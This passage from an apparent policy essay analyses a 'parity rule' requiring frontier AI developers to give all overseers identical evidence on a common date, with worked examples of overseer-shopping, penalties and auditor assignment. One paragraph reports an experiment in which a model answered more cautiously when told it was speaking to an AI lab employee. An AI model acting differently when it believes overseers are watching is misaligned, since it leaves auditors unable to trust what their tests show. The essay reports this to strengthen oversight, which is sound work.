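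| Penalties | No overseer may approve on a file it knows to be incomplete. A deliberate omission suspends existing approvals and leads to a fine. |

### When the duty starts and who is on the list

A disclosure duty is easiest to enforce if it starts at a model's release. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes deployment the deadline for a developer's public report on a new model. This would often be too late for overseers, because the developer may already have used one favourable verdict to win another. The draft parity rule therefore starts the duty at the first disclosure to any overseer, which also covers models that a company uses only internally. This could discourage developers from asking for early advice, so a rule-writer might exempt conversations about test methods that reveal no results.

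A long list of overseers increases the risk that dangerous details will leak. If each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 4% with two overseers and 15% with eight. But the developer must not be able to shorten the list, or it could remove the overseer it fears most.

Letting overseers opt in to receiving developers' reports is a reasonable compromise. The July bill does this for state attorneys general, who receive the reports only if they ask. An overseer with no staff to read the reports can then choose not to receive them, but it should say so publicly, because any approval it gives will depend on someone else's work.

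### What each overseer receives

An institute that tests for cyberattacks will want material that an incident-reporting office doesn't need, so requiring identical files would be the simplest content rule but wouldn't suit every overseer. The draft could require developers to give all overseers the same core file and to send any answer given to one overseer to the rest. Where something has to differ, the developer would explain why, as drug companies do under the WHO procedure.

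The core file should include results with safeguards on and off, and identify the exact model version behind each result. Every overseer should be able to test that version for the same number of hours, even if some use only a few.

Even the same version may behave differently for different users. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which the research lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when told it was talking to an AI lab employee. Overseers could reduce this problem by running some tests under a shared, neutral identity.

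A parity rule should cover interviews with staff as well as documents, because documents alone won't put overseers on an equal footing. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Rule 17g-5 discouraged conversation, so the draft requires only a note of any new facts within a day, and an invitation to the other overseers if a briefing could change a verdict.

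Developers will object that all this exposes trade secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the security risks of different kinds of access after three workshops and consultations with experts. Overall risk was highest for the power to alter a model's internals and lowest for querying the model and seeing test results, although the risk of accidentally exposing those results was high. The ratings are only indicative, and the project, which Google supported, did not consider access by government regulators. Still, the ratings suggest that developers can share test results with several overseers much more safely than the model itself.

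The July bill shows how a law can protect a developer's secrets without hiding evidence from its compliance auditor. The developer may require the auditor to read material on company premises and may restrict note-taking, but it must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes. A parity rule could use the same protections and also temporarily bar an overseer's staff from working for a rival developer.

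### The two-overseer example under the rule

In the running example, both overseers start at 50%. The lenient one approves at 60% and the strict one at 80%. The table shows what happens when a regime adopts only some of the clauses.

| Clauses in force | Expected approvals that stand | Chance that the lenient overseer's approval stands for an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.458 | 1/3 |
| Shared evidence, but the lenient overseer decides first | 1.458 | 1/3 |
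| One decision date, but separate files | 1.458 | 1/3 |
| Shared evidence and one decision date | 1.25 | 1/8 |
| Shared evidence and an effective right to reopen | 1.25 | 1/8 |

Without the rule, the developer can aim for 60% confidence with the lenient overseer and 80% with the strict one, and get about 146 approvals per 100 models.

If both overseers must decide on the same evidence on the same date, the developer does best by aiming for 80% with both. Of every 100 models, 62.5 pass and get two approvals each, for a total of 125. The lenient overseer approves 12.5 unsafe models instead of 33.

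If the lenient overseer decides first but can reopen its decisions, it initially approves 83 models. The harder test then shows that about 21 of them are unsafe, and the lenient overseer withdraws those approvals. Each overseer again ends up approving 62.5 models.

This result requires shared evidence, but shared evidence alone isn't enough. A duty to share every result immediately doesn't help the lenient overseer if it must decide before the harder test is run. A common date doesn't help if the overseers have different files. A regime therefore needs the content clause plus a common date, reopening, or both. A common date is better at preventing harm, while reopening is more practical when overseers work to different legal deadlines.

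Parity removes only part of the developer's advantage. With a test that always revealed the truth, the developer would get 1.00 approvals, so it still gains 0.25 by designing the test. To remove the rest of the advantage, overseers would have to choose some of the tests. The July bill would let the new regulator order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, which would give it some control over which tests are run.

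### The rubber-stamping example under the rule

In the other example, a developer needs approval from both an auditor and an institute. It succeeds 60% of the time by giving the file only to the auditor, because the institute then relies on the auditor's judgment and approves too. An overseer gains 1 from a suitable model, loses 1 from an unsuitable one, and loses 0.1 by reading the file.

Under the rule, the institute has the file too. If it trusted the auditor, it would approve 40 suitable and 20 unsuitable models out of every 100, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Reading the file would let it approve only the 40 suitable ones, which would be worth 0.3 after subtracting 0.1 for the effort. It therefore reads the file, and the chance of full approval falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

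The improvement comes from the content clause. A common date alone would not help, because the institute's approval has no effect unless the auditor also approves. An institute without the file could therefore still approve the model and rely on the auditor to catch a bad one.

However, the rule can give the auditor a reason to approve a model without reading the file. Once the auditor expects the institute to read it, the auditor can earn 0.4 by approving unread, compared with 0.3 by reading. This is harmless in the example because any model that suits the institute also suits the auditor. If their questions were less closely related, a problem that only the auditor would have spotted could be missed. Each verdict should therefore come with a list of what its author examined.

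The institute will also stop reading if the file takes too much effort. When the institute and the auditor decide at the same time, the institute does better to trust the auditor once the effort of reading exceeds 0.2. If the institute could wait for an auditor that had read the file, it would avoid wasting effort on models the auditor refused, and the limit would rise to one-third. Rule-writers may therefore have to choose between simultaneous decisions and saving a small overseer's time. A standard index of the file or public funding for more staff would help in either case.

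### When the date arrives or a government wants to go first

A common date also requires a rule for overseers that haven't finished by then. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a developer may benefit from overloading the smallest overseer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this problem in a proposal that lets developers release a model if the American testing centre misses its deadline. The requirement would then bind developers only when the centre had enough staff to keep up.

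If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed overseer could block a good model indefinitely. The draft could allow one short extension, after which the overseer would have to publish "no verdict". Customers would at least know not to treat that as approval.

A home government may insist on seeing a model before foreign overseers do. The June executive order asks participating developers to give the US government up to 30 days with certain models before trusted partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The criteria for choosing those models are classified. The White House's request in September had a similar aim. A government may well need that time to repair its own systems.

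In the two-overseer example, the order of reading makes no difference as long as no approval takes effect early. A parity rule could therefore give the government a 30-day head start if it announced no verdict during that time and the other overseers then got 30 days of their own. This could delay a release by up to 60 days. To save time, the developer could give the other overseers everything except details of unrepaired flaws during the first 30 days.

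### Reopening and penalties

A right to reopen is weaker when overseers dislike using it. In the earlier example where the lenient overseer was reluctant to withdraw approvals, it left doubtful ones in place, so the developer kept two-thirds of its gain from sequencing. The draft makes approvals lapse by default. To keep one, the lenient overseer would have to confirm that it was still at least 60% confident, the same standard as for a new approval.

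Automatic lapses could be unfair to customers who depend on a model, and a rival could try to trigger them with trivial findings. The rule should therefore apply only to evidence that could plausibly change the verdict. It should also work quickly. If the full value of an approval builds up evenly over a year, the developer keeps about 8% of its gain from sequencing under a 30-day limit and about half under a 180-day limit.

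The July FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a licensed verifier to send the regulator and the developer a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But the verifier can act only on evidence that reaches it, so this duty would work better alongside a parity rule.

The bill also sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Suppose a developer hides a bad result for 90 days to win an approval worth $500 million. The maximum fine would be $90 million, so a developer that keeps the approval profits from hiding the result even if discovery is certain. If discovery also wipes out the approval's value, hiding the result is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 85%. If losing the approval costs the developer another $2 billion in other business, that threshold falls to 19%. Suspension is therefore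 likely to deter developers much more than the fine, although an overseer may hesitate to use such a severe penalty for a minor omission.

Both penalties depend on someone discovering the omission. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. A parity rule should let employees and outside testers report a missing test directly to any listed overseer, even if their contracts forbid it.

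### Exceptions for dangerous information

Some evidence is too dangerous to send to everyone on the list. A test report might include working instructions for an attack, and a private auditor may not be equipped to protect it. The rule can handle this with tiered access, delayed release and logged exceptions, but a developer could abuse each of them.

With tiered access, every listed overseer gets the main results, and only those with suitable security get the sensitive details. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels, from querying a model to full access to its internals and training data. They found that decisions about access were still ad hoc. A developer could therefore move an unwelcome result into a tier that its most lenient overseer can't reach. Assigning each subject to a tier in the test register before the results are known would prevent this.

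Tiers can restore the full gain from sequencing. If only the strict overseer sees the harder test, the lenient one still wrongly approves a third of all models. A cleared overseer could correct this without sharing the details, by telling the lenient one whether the full evidence still supports 60% confidence. That yes-or-no answer would bring the total back down to 1.25, provided the lenient overseer trusted it.

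Delaying the release of a finding makes sense when someone is already fixing the flaw. The July FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let a developer postpone its public report on a model deployed confidentially for security reasons, as long as the regulator receives the report on time. A developer could misuse such a delay to withhold a bad result until the overseers have decided, but it gains nothing from the delay if the common date is postponed too.

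The last safeguard is a log that would record, for each withheld item, the subject, the reason, the date, who has seen the item and when the exception ends. A developer could still make the entries too vague to be useful, so someone independent must be able to check them. Under the July bill, a federal or state official who thinks a redaction is too broad can request a review. The regulator has 30 days to decide and can read the full text in private if necessary.

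That arrangement is stronger than one in which the company makes the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings, while Anthropic keeps the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Under his proposal, Anthropic could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would still be a political and commercial question. Outsiders could test the promise by having a cleared reviewer count how many redacted and unredacted findings were unfavourable.

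### Whether developers would test less or leave

A duty to share every result may discourage a developer from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, model a seller who can test a product without buyers seeing. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers treat silence as bad news, so the seller tests and reports the result. If the law makes sellers disclose whatever they know, a silent seller can credibly claim not to have tested, and may choose not to test.

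*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) also finds that a duty to disclose weakens the incentive to acquire information. The duty can still be desirable, because sellers who can reveal good news and hide bad news may spend too much on acquiring information. Both papers concern buyers and sellers, but an unsafe AI model can also harm people who are neither.

The running example shows when a developer would stop testing. Suppose its model has passed one test, which leaves both overseers at 75%, so it can count on the lenient overseer's approval. A second test of the same kind has a 75% chance of a pass, which would win both approvals. A failure would lower both overseers to 30% and win neither. Under parity, the developer expects 1.5 approvals if it runs the second test and one if it stops, so it runs the test. It would skip the test if it valued the strict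 overseer's approval less than a third as much as the lenient one's.

The remedy is to require a minimum set of tests and treat a missing test as a failed one. Overseers would have to update the set often, since a fixed list would soon miss new dangers. They could also run some tests themselves, so that a developer couldn't keep them from getting results by not testing its own model.

Developers can also leave a voluntary scheme. In the example, a developer that drops the strict overseer can expect 0.833 approvals from the lenient one, compared with a total of 1.25 from both under parity. It would therefore stay if the two approvals were equally valuable, but leave if the strict approval were worth less than a third as much as the other. This is a serious risk for testing institutes whose verdicts have little commercial value.

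Large customers and insurers could reduce the risk by requiring a verdict from every listed overseer. Otherwise, only a legal duty is likely to keep a reluctant developer in the scheme. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### Assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose

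A parity rule gives auditors the same files, but a developer that picks its own auditor can still choose a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies.

Randomly assigning an auditor constrains the developer more if the developer must fix its tests before learning which auditor it has. Suppose there are three auditors, with thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the developer needs one approval. If it can choose its auditor, it picks the first and succeeds 83% of the time. If the clearinghouse assigns one at random and the developer then designs its tests to suit that auditor, it succeeds 72% of the time on average. If it has to fix its tests before the assignment, its best plan is to aim for the strictest auditor's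 80% threshold, and it succeeds 62.5% of the time, whichever auditor it draws.

The federation's fee scheme would be optional, so a company could leave after drawing an auditor it disliked. Companies should have to commit before the draw. The body that assigns auditors must also be independent, which is harder if, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports, officials at the American testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office.

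The pool of auditors may also be small. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers, but it had recently hired someone from Anthropic. A clearinghouse would have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest case by case, and with only two or three qualified firms, it might have none left to assign.

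The July FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives instead lets the largest developers choose among government-licensed verifiers. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competition will improve verifiers' methods and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence for inadequate work. Policy Gradients also favours this approach because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. These are real advantages, but verifiers could also compete by being quick and undemanding. Catastrophic failures are rare, so a weak verifier might keep its licence for years.

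The bill limits what a developer can hide. A verifier must send each report to the regulator and the company at the same time, and describe any important limits on its access. But the verification section doesn't make the company list the verifiers it approached earlier, or require two overseers to receive the same evidence.

Government evaluators would remove a developer's choice of verifier. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would place such evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verifiers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster to set up than a private market, and more independent. Government evaluators would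 still be only one of several overseers, so they would need permission to share their findings with the others.

Assigned auditors would be the best of these options once enough qualified firms exist, because they prevent forum shopping without giving one government agency control of every verdict. Until then, it looks more practical to use licensed verifiers under a parity rule, with a government overseer who can repeat their tests.

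### What could start by contract

Much of the draft could go into the contracts that six companies are due to sign with auditors by 31 December. An auditor could demand the full test register, a list of earlier enquiries, a fee that doesn't depend on its verdict, the right to withdraw its opinion, and permission to share its evidence with other overseers. According to Stan, each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The committee could ask whether the contract includes these terms.

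Testing institutes could add similar terms to their voluntary agreements. An earlier arrangement with the American centre let developers have Scale AI test a model once and then share the results with a network of safety institutes "if desired". Automatic sharing would make this a limited parity rule. If only one institute required such terms, developers might go elsewhere, so several would have to adopt them together.

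Contracts bind only those who sign them, so it would take a law to fine developers, protect whistleblowers, assign auditors and stop a company from choosing an auditor with weaker terms. American states could begin with a common form for the reports they already require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and this similarity should make a common form easier to adopt.

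Making a foreign government share classified results or give up its first look at a model would take an agreement between governments, because neither a contract nor one country's law can force it to. The agreement could begin with the confidentiality arrangements that drug regulators use, but limits on a head start would probably need a treaty, because a government under pressure could easily abandon an informal promise.
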